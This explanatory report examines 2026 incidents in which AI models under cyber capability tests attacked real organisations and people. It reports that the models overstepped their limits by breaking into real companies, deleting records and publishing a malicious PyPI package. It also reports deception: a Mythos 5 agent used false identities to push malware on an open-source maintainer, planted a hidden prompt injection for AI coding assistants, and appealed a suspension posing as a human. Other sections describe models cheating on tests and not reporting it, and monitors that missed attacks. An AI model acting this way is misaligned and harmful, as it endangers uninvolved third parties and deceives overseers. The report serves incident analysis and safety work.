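# Who is responsible when an AI model breaks into real systems during a capability test

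## What is a cyber capability test with safeguards off, and who takes part in it?

In 2026, three AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI models being tested for hacking skills had attacked real organisations and people who had no part in the tests.

A cyber capability test measures how well an AI model can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. The model works as an agent, using software that lets it run commands on a computer, read the output and choose its next step, sometimes for hundreds of turns with no person involved. The developer, meaning the company that trained the model, runs such tests before release or brings in an outside evaluator to run them. Developers set thresholds of hacking ability above which a model needs closer assessment or stronger protection. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI firms, developers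 then have to judge from evidence whether a model has reached a threshold and which safeguards are sufficient.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a released model from helping with an attack. The developer or the evaluator usually removes some of them for a capability test.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

The basic format is the capture-the-flag task, which comes from the training of human security experts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how it works. The tester gives the model a fictional scenario, hides a piece of secret text (the flag) on another machine on the network, and asks the model to break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. Anthropic began in February 2025 by running its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model on Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges, and has since added benchmarks that measure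 whether a model can find previously unknown vulnerabilities.

A flag is easy to score because the model either returns the right text or does not, but a correct flag is weaker evidence of how the model got it. OpenAI was running a flag-based benchmark called ExploitGym when its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the published version of ExploitGym checks both the flag and whether the model reached it through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's in-house version did not check how the model reached the flag.

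Single tasks of this kind test skills in isolation, but a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. Evaluators therefore also build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a range called "The Last Ones". It simulates a corporate network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

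Ranges are easier than most real networks. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview's result is therefore evidence about small, weakly defended company networks, and AISI did not claim that the model could get into well-defended ones.

Every test has a scope, meaning the systems the model may attack and the methods it may use. In a range, the scope is normally only the simulated network. An action outside the scope that the test's operators intended is unsanctioned, even if nobody explained that scope to the model. The model's instructions may not state the full scope. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt in the AISI test that went wrong in July 2026 listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but included no rule about what the agents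 could do on the open internet.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability test is meant to measure the most a model can achieve. Setting up the test so that the model performs at its best is called elicitation, which involves giving the model enough time and computing power as well as removing filters. AISI let each model on its range use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

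Propensity, unlike capability, is what a model tends to do when it has a choice, including whether it refuses a harmful request and whether it stays within its instructions when it gets stuck. If a tester orders a model to attack a network and it succeeds, the tester learns that the model can attack networks, but little about whether it would do so unasked. OpenAI similarly says that evaluations with lowered safeguards measure underlying capability, not how models ordinarily behave in public use.

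In practice, a capability test produces evidence of both capability and propensity. A model that cannot solve a task as set may look for a way around it, and AISI calls such out-of-scope behaviour in its cyber tests cheating. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably report it when asked. Cheating spoils the capability measurement, since a model can appear to have solved a hard problem when it has exploited a flaw in the test. It is also evidence of propensity, but under unusual conditions, since the model has been told to hack, its filters are off, and the task may be close to impossible. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) therefore says that the institute cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour it saw would be in other settings.

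### The layers of safeguards

The word "safeguards" covers several mechanisms, and testers can remove one while leaving others in place.

The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. This training changes the same parameters that hold everything else the model has learned, so an operator cannot simply switch the refusals off. The developer has to supply a different version of the model, either one with weaker refusals or a "helpful-only" model that was never trained to decline harmful requests.

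A cyber classifier is a filter that checks requests to the model, or the model's outputs, and blocks those it identifies as dangerous hacking. It is separate from the model, so the developer can turn it off for one customer or one test without changing the model.

Misuse monitoring is the search for signs that someone is using a released model to do harm. It is separate from test supervision, in which the operator watches what the agent does during a run. A test can run without misuse monitoring and still be closely supervised.

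The tests behind the 2026 incidents removed different combinations of these layers:

- In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models ran without classifiers or misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. They were not helpful-only models.
- AISI ran its July test with the developers' cyber classifiers disabled. It had not previously been clear to the institute that models with alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its developer intends) needed an explicit instruction to avoid social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access.
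- In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) used models with reduced cyber refusals and no production classifiers. OpenAI adds in its later technical report that the models also lacked the system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and automatic review systems of its released products.

So "safeguards off" rarely means that every safeguard is off, and which ones were off matters in explaining each intrusion. Missing safety training can't explain the Anthropic cases, because the models had it. But they may have had little reason to apply that training, since they were instructed to attack as part of a capture-the-flag task and the prompt presented the targets as simulated.

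The fullest way to remove safeguards is to use a helpful-only model, which does not refuse requests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes access to such a model as "black-box", meaning that the evaluator can send queries and read answers but not see the model's internal workings. An evaluator can therefore use the model without holding a copy of it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a real cyberattack, but they think this kind of risk is manageable through technical, legal and physical controls on the evaluator. The 2026 incidents raised the separate possibility of harm when the evaluator means well.

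### Why testers take safeguards away

Turning safeguards off lets testers measure a model's skill separately from its restrictions. If the refusals and classifiers stay on, a failure to capture the flag could mean either that the model doesn't know how to attack the server or that the safeguards stopped it. Charnock and colleagues call an undetected dangerous capability a false negative, and they argue that a released model's guardrails can hide the full extent of what it can do.

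What a model can do without its filters matters because users find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past the model's refusals and classifiers. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer who reports results only with safeguards applied can make a system look less dangerous than it would be once someone jailbreaks it. A developer also has to know what the model can do before deciding how strong the filters must be, which is the reason both Anthropic and OpenAI give for their own tests. Running a model with and without its filters also lets an evaluator estimate how much protection they provide.

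This is a good argument for measuring capability without filters, but it does not settle where such a test should run. Anthropic accepts that testing this way is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained, and says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. OpenAI similarly says the guardrails on its released products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. These are the companies' own assessments. If they are right, removing the safeguards took away a barrier that would have worked, and the tests relied more heavily on containment as a result.

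### Why some tests have internet access

These tests usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain the model's actions. Whether a sandbox should have outbound access, a network route to the public internet, depends on what the tester wants to learn. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations have no outbound access, and the model is told this in the prompt.

Internet access, like the removal of filters, is meant to keep a test from understating the danger. Human attackers download tools and look things up, so an agent that can't do so may fail at a task that a criminal using the same model at home could complete. AISI enabled internet access so that agents could download what they needed and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. Irregular, the company that hosted the Anthropic tests, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet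 access is at times critical because threat scenarios are less realistic without it.

A test environment can fall between full isolation and open internet access. OpenAI gave its agents no direct internet connection but let them install software packages through an internal server that fetched and stored copies from outside. For some other work, it provided web content through a centrally controlled cache. With this kind of limited access, an agent can get many of the tools it needs without being able to connect to arbitrary machines.

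AISI's decision to combine an open internet connection with disabled classifiers drew criticism. Willison (2026), who writes a weblog on language models, found the lack of network restrictions the most surprising part of AISI's account. Given both decisions, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". AISI has said it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most evaluation work, with tighter controls on internet access.

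### The parties

The developer trains the model and decides who may run it without safeguards. AISI could switch off the classifiers on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because both companies treat it as a trusted testing partner. The test designer writes the task, the prompt and the simulated network. The operator runs and monitors the test and controls its network connection. An evaluator is any organisation that acts as test designer, operator or both.

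One organisation can hold several of these roles. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and operator. AISI ran its own test on ranges inside its own research environment, with models that other companies had built. AISI has argued that a state body, unlike a company, can bring the expertise to judge risks to national security.

Two firms can also split the designer's role, as Anthropic and Irregular did in the tests that Anthropic disclosed. Irregular builds and hosts test environments for developers, typically running thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. One of its scenarios tests whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company reach a confidential database. In the disclosed tests, Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, while Irregular supplied the environment and chose the name of the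 fictional target. Neither firm knew that the machines had a live internet connection, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two.

A single supplier may serve many developers, including competitors. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported that models reached the public internet during testing by Irregular. Anthropic later found another case, from January 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* says that all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations that Irregular had built.

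The remaining parties never agreed to take part. Security professionals hired by a company to attack its own systems have its permission. Hugging Face gave no permission, and neither did the business whose web address happened to match the name of a fictional target. The volunteers and professionals who maintain open-source software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, hadn't agreed either. In the AISI test, an agent tried to pressure one of these maintainers into accepting malicious code.

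### Three network conditions

In each of these cases, a model reached the public internet. The table sorts the cases by what the operator intended and how the model became connected.

| Network condition | What the operator intended | How the model reached the internet | Where it occurred in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted on purpose | An open connection, for tools and realism | The operator enabled it | AISI's test of models from several developers |
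| Access left open by mistake | No connection | A misconfiguration left a route open | Tests in environments from Irregular, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta |
| Access obtained by the model | Software packages only, through an internal server | The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server | OpenAI's internal test, which led to the Hugging Face break-in |

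## What happened when the UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access?

In July 2026, AISI deliberately gave AI agents open internet access, and some of them used it to attack people unconnected to the test. No agent broke out of its sandbox or tried to attack AISI's own systems. The incident therefore resulted from how AISI set up the test and what the models did with their access, not from a faulty sandbox.

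### The test and its results

AISI was comparing the existing version of a cyber range called "Doing Life", DL-v1, with a new, harder version, DL-v2. It tested seven models on them in 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Gooding, who summarized AISI's technical report for the security firm Socket in *UK Cyber Test*, writes that each agent had a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with standard intrusion tools, and could run commands and write code without a person approving its steps. According to OpenAI, AISI told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag.

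AISI deliberately chose the test's two most permissive conditions, an open internet connection and disabled cyber classifiers. AISI says this combination does not reflect how developers offer the models to the public. But some outside customers can get one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with fewer filters than the public gets. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work, and without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart.

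AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

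The figure of nine runs for Mythos 5 comes from subtracting the single run that produced both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions from the total. AISI did not name the five other models. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

### The attack on an open-source project

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. A Mythos 5 agent could not find a way into the simulated network, so it searched GitHub for names from the fictional scenario. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a commentary on the technical report, traces the agent's next steps to two coincidences. One programmer's GitHub project had a keyword from the test in its name. Activity around that project led the agent to a second programmer, whose email address shared a term with the range's DNS records, which match names to machines on a network.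 The agent concluded that both programmers and their software were part of the exercise, although neither programmer had any connection with AISI.

The agent then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to reach whoever installs it. It targeted myNetwork, a network-scanning program, and expected a machine inside the range to download the altered version automatically once the project's maintainer had accepted and released the change. The agent was mistaken, because the project had nothing to do with the range. According to Chaos Labs, earlier versions of the malicious code could still have compromised programmers or users if the maintainer had accepted the change and someone had run it. The final version relied on an address inside the range and would not have worked anywhere else.

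The agent hid the code in what looked like an ordinary bug fix and submitted it under a false identity. It also looked up the two programmers' email addresses and sent five file transfers from invented senders. Two of these carried malicious files, and the others tried to persuade the maintainer to accept the change. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent was partly seeking GitHub credentials, which would have let it approve the change itself.

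It also tried to recruit other AI systems. On a GitHub discussion page, it planted instructions to download and run a script. A person viewing the page would not see them, but an AI coding assistant reading the underlying text would. Security researchers call this a prompt injection.

It is unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. iTnews reports that at one point it reasoned that the year was probably 2026 and that the GitHub it was using was the real site. The agent still later treated the two programmers as part of the scenario. In August, AISI described the evidence as mixed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated.

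### Who stopped the attack

A student noticed that the proposed change to myNetwork contained hidden malware and posted a warning on the project's page. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old who studies computer science at the University of Texas at Dallas. More than 20 employers had turned him down for summer internships, and he had gone to GitHub to build a record of useful contributions.

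The agent denied it. It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to say that the code was clean and to press the maintainer to accept it. The agent planned to delay the second account's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated," according to AISI's published summary of the agent's reasoning. This is strong evidence that the agent meant to deceive its readers, even if it thought they were characters in an exercise. It also edited its earlier posts and explained the malicious code as an accidental leftover from private testing.

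Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in a container, a sealed-off environment on his own computer, and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it. While the code ran, the agent briefly gained control inside the container and looked for GitHub credentials. It found none, and AISI saw no evidence that it got any further. Demir stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". Demir thought he was dealing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

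According to AISI's summary of the incident, a human maintainer caught the malicious code. Reuters gives Demir more of the credit, because he publicly identified the malware and kept arguing when two apparently separate users contradicted him. The maintainer was still essential, because only someone in charge of the project could refuse the change. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

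Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher on software supply-chain security, told Reuters that human hackers had tried at least once before to trick an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code. He expects autonomous agents to allow far more attempts. AISI had not previously seen a model deceive a real person this seriously without being prompted to.

### How agents reused each other's accounts

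AISI meant each run to be a separate attempt at the range. But all the agents could read the same public internet, so traces one agent left there could help the next.

In another run, a Mythos 5 agent created 145 code repositories (online project folders) and four organisations on GitHub. It also posted its account's access token, which works much like a password, on a public page. Agents in other runs found the token, took control of the account and used a shared repository to leave instructions for one another.

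Accounts differ on whether this cooperation was deliberate from the start. iTnews says the agent leaked its credentials on purpose for other agents to find. Gooding says it published the token so that its own malicious code could receive commands through GitHub, and the other agents then found it. In either case, at least one agent later sought help from others working on the same challenge. AISI found public messages in which the agent offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts.

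In the run with the 145 repositories, the agent's malicious code also ran on GitHub's own machines. It ran inside at least 53 containers used by Dependabot, a GitHub service that automatically checks whether the outside software a project relies on needs updating. GitHub builds these containers to run untrusted code, and AISI found no evidence that the agent got out of them. When GitHub suspended the account, the agent appealed while posing as a human.

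GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder, and the model did not try to deceive a maintainer or put malicious code into someone else's project in either. In the first, it picked up the token that a Mythos 5 agent had left and used it to check whether a system in the range was fetching updates from GitHub. It also opened accounts with outside internet services (six providers in all, according to iTnews) and got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. In the second, it made a server on its test machine reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code for a known flaw in software on the range. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server. AISI counted both actions as unsanctioned because they used real accounts and services outside the range and the task did not require them.

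AISI says it has found no real-world harm resulting from the agents' actions. Chaos Labs points out that this is a narrow finding. The agents created real accounts, and their code ran in Demir's container and on GitHub's machines. Demir and the maintainer still had to deal with an attack, and GitHub had to help clean up after it.

### What the rates can and cannot show

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (about 3%). These rates don't measure how often the two models misbehave in general.

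The test was narrow and its conditions were unusual. Every run used one of two versions of the same range, with the classifiers off and the internet open, and AISI had told the agents to break into a network. Some runs also had a faulty prompt. The same models could have produced very different results on a different range or with a correct prompt.

The runs were not independent. In the one run counted against GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used a token from another model's run, and it might have acted differently without that token. Several agents reused the same account, so one agent's conduct may have increased the number of runs in which AISI found a problem.

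The samples are also small. Even if the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 0.5% to 15% for one case in 35, and about 11% to 35% for nine in 43. The lack of incidents in the other five models is even weaker evidence, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in one run out of five would have about a 13% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

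The rates also give very different actions equal weight. A run counts as out of scope if the agent tried to trick a maintainer into accepting malware, but also if it only exposed its own attack tools to the internet, as happened in four Mythos 5 runs. So "one in five" is not the rate at which Mythos 5 attacked people. The figures do show that the behaviour happened in more than one run, and that Mythos 5 went out of scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in this test.

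### The causes AISI identified

AISI first cites the persistence of the agent, which took these actions to complete the task and kept looking for other routes when the intended one failed. The other causes AISI lists concern its own choices.

The most concrete of these is an error in the prompt. AISI reused the prompt it had written for DL-v1 on the new range, DL-v2. Gooding reports that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt therefore declared the agent's intended first target out of scope. An agent that followed these instructions had no permitted way to begin. It could give up, attack a system that AISI had told it to leave alone, or look for a route that the instructions did not mention, which is what the agent that found myNetwork did.

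AISI thinks near-impossible tasks probably push models towards more transgressive solutions, but it does not attribute the whole incident to the error. In some runs, agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so the error was not necessary for the behaviour. The error may have made the behaviour worse, since it was present in both of the most serious runs, but two runs are too few to tell. A proper test would compare runs that differed only in the prompt.

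A second cause was the prompt, which had no rule on internet use and did not forbid the agents to manipulate people. A human security tester would normally understand that permission to attack one network does not extend to strangers' software. AISI now suggests that clearer limits, including an explicit instruction not to deceive real people, might help. The July runs did not include such an instruction, so they can't show whether it would have worked.

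AISI also had no monitoring designed for this test. Its general security systems monitored its outgoing network traffic, but according to SC Media, no second AI model checked each action as the agents took it. Such a monitor might have blocked the first false account or the malicious change to myNetwork. The classifiers were also off, so the main thing keeping the agents away from outsiders was the set of limits in the prompt, which were incomplete and, in some runs, wrong.

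These technical failings stemmed from AISI's judgement, carried over from earlier models, that open internet access was an acceptable risk. The institute had reason to reconsider once Mythos Preview had taken over one of its simulated networks. It also had the means to restrict access. AISI says it was already using fine-grained network controls in every evaluation except the cyber ranges, where it was asking models to attack. This suggests that existing safeguards might have prevented the incident.

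In its blog post, AISI calls the disabled classifiers central to what followed but leaves them out of its list of causes. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the technical report lists disabled safeguards as one of five possible contributing factors. A source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) suggests another cause, that the companies had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so the two sides had different expectations of how internet-enabled tests would run. This fits AISI's test, where the access was deliberate, but it comes from one unnamed person, and AISI's published list of causes mentions no such disagreement.

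### Detection and containment

AISI found the problem on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began. Its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions while it set up false accounts. Because the use of Tor triggered the alert, an agent that connected to GitHub directly might have gone unnoticed for longer.

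People outside AISI had already seen signs of trouble. Demir had posted his warning while the agent was still running and could argue with him. In the other Mythos 5 run, GitHub had suspended the account in time for the agent to appeal. Neither Demir nor GitHub could have known that the accounts belonged to a government test, and AISI was not watching the agents closely enough to see the warning or the suspension as it happened.

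Staff from the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and found the malicious change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had declared a security incident, ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the machines involved. It also suspended access across the institute to the models Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It then notified the people and companies affected and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

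AISI learned the full extent of the activity only when it reviewed all 122 runs. They contained 212,840 messages, so staff used automated scanning to pick out suspicious passages for experts to read. AISI also began searching transcripts of older tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, and had scanned around 40,000 of them by the time iTnews reported on the incident.

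## What happened in tests that were meant to be offline?

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. In the other 2026 cases, the people running the tests believed the models could not get online. In Irregular's tests, someone had left a connection open by mistake, and in OpenAI's own test, the models obtained one themselves.

Some of the Irregular cases happened months before the OpenAI one, but they became known because of it. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases, and Irregular began telling its other clients about the problem only after Anthropic had found it.

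### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which a model might have got online. By the next day it had identified six runs in which models had broken into three organisations' systems.

Each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. In its prompts, Anthropic wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, and it did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

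Four of the six runs belong to one incident, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of data from the company's live systems. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found. In September, it added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The deletions, which the July report did not mention, mean that the incident involved damage as well as unauthorised access.

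The incident with the widest reach involved Claude Mythos 5. A document in the fictional environment told new employees to install a package from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package did not exist, so the model published a malicious one under the same name and expected the fictional company's machines to install it. To do this, it first needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. The model tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

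The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent some of that company's credentials back to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems, including a database. The model had not targeted this company and had no information that it existed. Anyone who publishes malware on a public registry cannot control who runs it, so the number of victims depended on who happened to download the package during that hour.

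In the remaining run, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target and searched online for alternatives. It scanned about 9,000 hosts (machines connected to the internet) and broke into one company's web application. It later identified that the machine it had entered was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, and it stopped. The 9,000 figure measures how widely the model searched, not the number of victims, because a scan only checks what a machine makes available to outsiders.

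The models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login, and Anthropic found no case where they used a complex vulnerability. A weaker model with the same instructions and the same open connection could therefore have caused some of the harm.

The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor guide to the risk, because in most of those runs the model presumably had a target it could reach and no reason to look elsewhere. A more useful figure would be how often a model attacked outsiders when the connection was open and the intended target was out of reach, but Anthropic's July report does not give it.

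### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's first search, which used an AI agent to read the transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and has since signed an agreement to investigate the incidents. The runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems.

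Anthropic says the model did this after it was unable to abort its task. If the test gave the model no working way to give up, a simple change to the set-up might have prevented the intrusion. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the other three, and so far considers it no more severe.

The fourth incident brings the total to seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In July, Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April, but the fourth happened in January, so models were getting out of these tests for about six months before either company noticed.

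Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the July search provided, but it still depends on one Claude model reviewing the work of another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic found that a new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

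In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September it described the models' behaviour as misaligned. It still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

### The same problem at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about an incident involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI describes almost the same circumstances as in the Opus 4.7 case: the models were running with reduced safeguards, they had been told they had no internet access, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. A model broke into the real website through a basic weakness, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

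OpenAI did not name the model. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's post names GPT-5.6 Sol only in connection with the AISI test.

Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark. A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), cites a more serious account from The Information, whose sources said the model had altered the other company's internal environment. Meta's statement does not mention any changes. Meta promised a full retrospective once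 it had the facts.

Google's case dates from May but was the last to become public. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google confirmed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered protected systems at three companies. In one run, the model tried passwords until one worked. In two other runs, it found and used login details that other companies had left in public code repositories.

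Google says the model stopped in each case once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that it caused no damage. Google does not regard the behaviour as misalignment. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that Google saw no need to disclose the incidents because they had done no harm. All of this comes from Google's own statement, and even by that account the model stopped only after it had broken in.

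Nobody outside these companies can say how many organisations the models broke into. Adding up the companies' figures could count the same victim more than once, because Irregular says that different models targeted the same real domain. Models from several competing developers may have broken into the business that owns it, and each developer may have reported the incident separately.

### How one mistake reached several clients

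Anthropic's tests combined a prompt written for an offline test with a live connection. Neither would have looked wrong to the firm responsible for it, because most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations are offline and some of Irregular's environments are connected. Only someone who compared the prompt with the network settings would have seen the mistake. In Meta's case, a source told Gold that there had been a rare problem with the set-up.

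This combination led to a chain of events that the clients' reports describe in similar terms. The model is ordered to break into a target but cannot reach it, or cannot reach it easily, so it searches more widely and finds real systems. Because its instructions rule out any internet access, it has a ready reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the simulation, and it is still under orders to attack.

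Irregular was using similar environments for several developers, so one wrong setting could cause the same problem for all of them. A developer could check its own transcripts, but it could not see that a competitor's model had attacked the same website. Only Irregular could have noticed the pattern. According to Anthropic, both it and Irregular could have examined transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

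The matching name made the problem worse but was not its root cause. It explains why Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model attacked a particular company, and Google also reported a matching name. But the malicious package and the scan of 9,000 hosts had nothing to do with a name, and Google's model entered two companies using login details it found elsewhere. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented all of these intrusions, while choosing a better name would have prevented only some.

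It is harder to tell how much the false statement in the prompt contributed. Anthropic thinks a truthful prompt might have changed how its models behaved when they met real systems. But Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real, so an accurate description of the network might not have stopped it. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly listed permitted and forbidden systems would more likely have kept the models off the internet. The public accounts of the Meta and Google cases do not include what the prompts said about internet access, so the evidence supports the complete chain only in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases.

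### What Irregular explained and what it left out

Irregular published its own postmortem on 14 August. It focuses on one test, the scenario with the malicious employee. Irregular's engineers chose a company name they believed was fictional. They normally check such names against existing companies and websites, but this time they missed a little-known domain.

According to the post, the models' instructions included the internal network addresses of the simulated target, and nothing told them to go to the real domain. In the great majority of runs, the models stayed inside the simulation. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The real website lacked several common protections, so most leading models could easily exploit it.

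Irregular plausibly explains that it didn't notice the attacks on real systems because logs from a hacking test are full of attacks the model is supposed to make. Ordinary security software flags nearly everything, so a reviewer has to pick out the few actions aimed at the wrong machine. But this explains only why the attacks were hard to recognise. A test that is supposed to be offline should produce no traffic to the public internet, and checking for such traffic would not have required telling a permitted attack from a forbidden one.

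Irregular writes that internet access was "unintentionally made available", and later that access "was enabled in the environment", but it never explains who or what opened the connection, how long it stayed open, or why nobody checked it against the clients' prompts. CyberScoop also noted that Irregular's post gives few details of the repairs.

Irregular also traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario". This does not fit Anthropic's report, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. The postmortem covers the matching name at length but does not discuss the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 hosts, and it gives no total for incidents or victims.

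The Record collected criticism of these gaps. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also found that the post gave three incompatible explanations of the name clash. "Human oversight" suggests somebody failed to follow a process, an obscure domain suggests the check could not have caught it, and Irregular's warning about newly registered domains suggests the clash arose after the test was built. Irregular's proposed remedy, checking names again before each run, fully addresses only the last of these. The Record also wrote that the post contained nothing new, which is a little harsh given the rate and the internal addresses. Woodward's complaint that outsiders cannot verify any of the post's claims is fairer.

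Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular in early August whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had experienced the problem. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details. That left open whether the problem had affected Google, which Irregular's website listed as a customer, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

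A week after the question, Irregular wrote that it had timed its postmortem to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks. Yet ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected AI companies about the issue in late July. If that is right, Irregular already knew that its public account left out a client. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but it could have kept that without writing "all".

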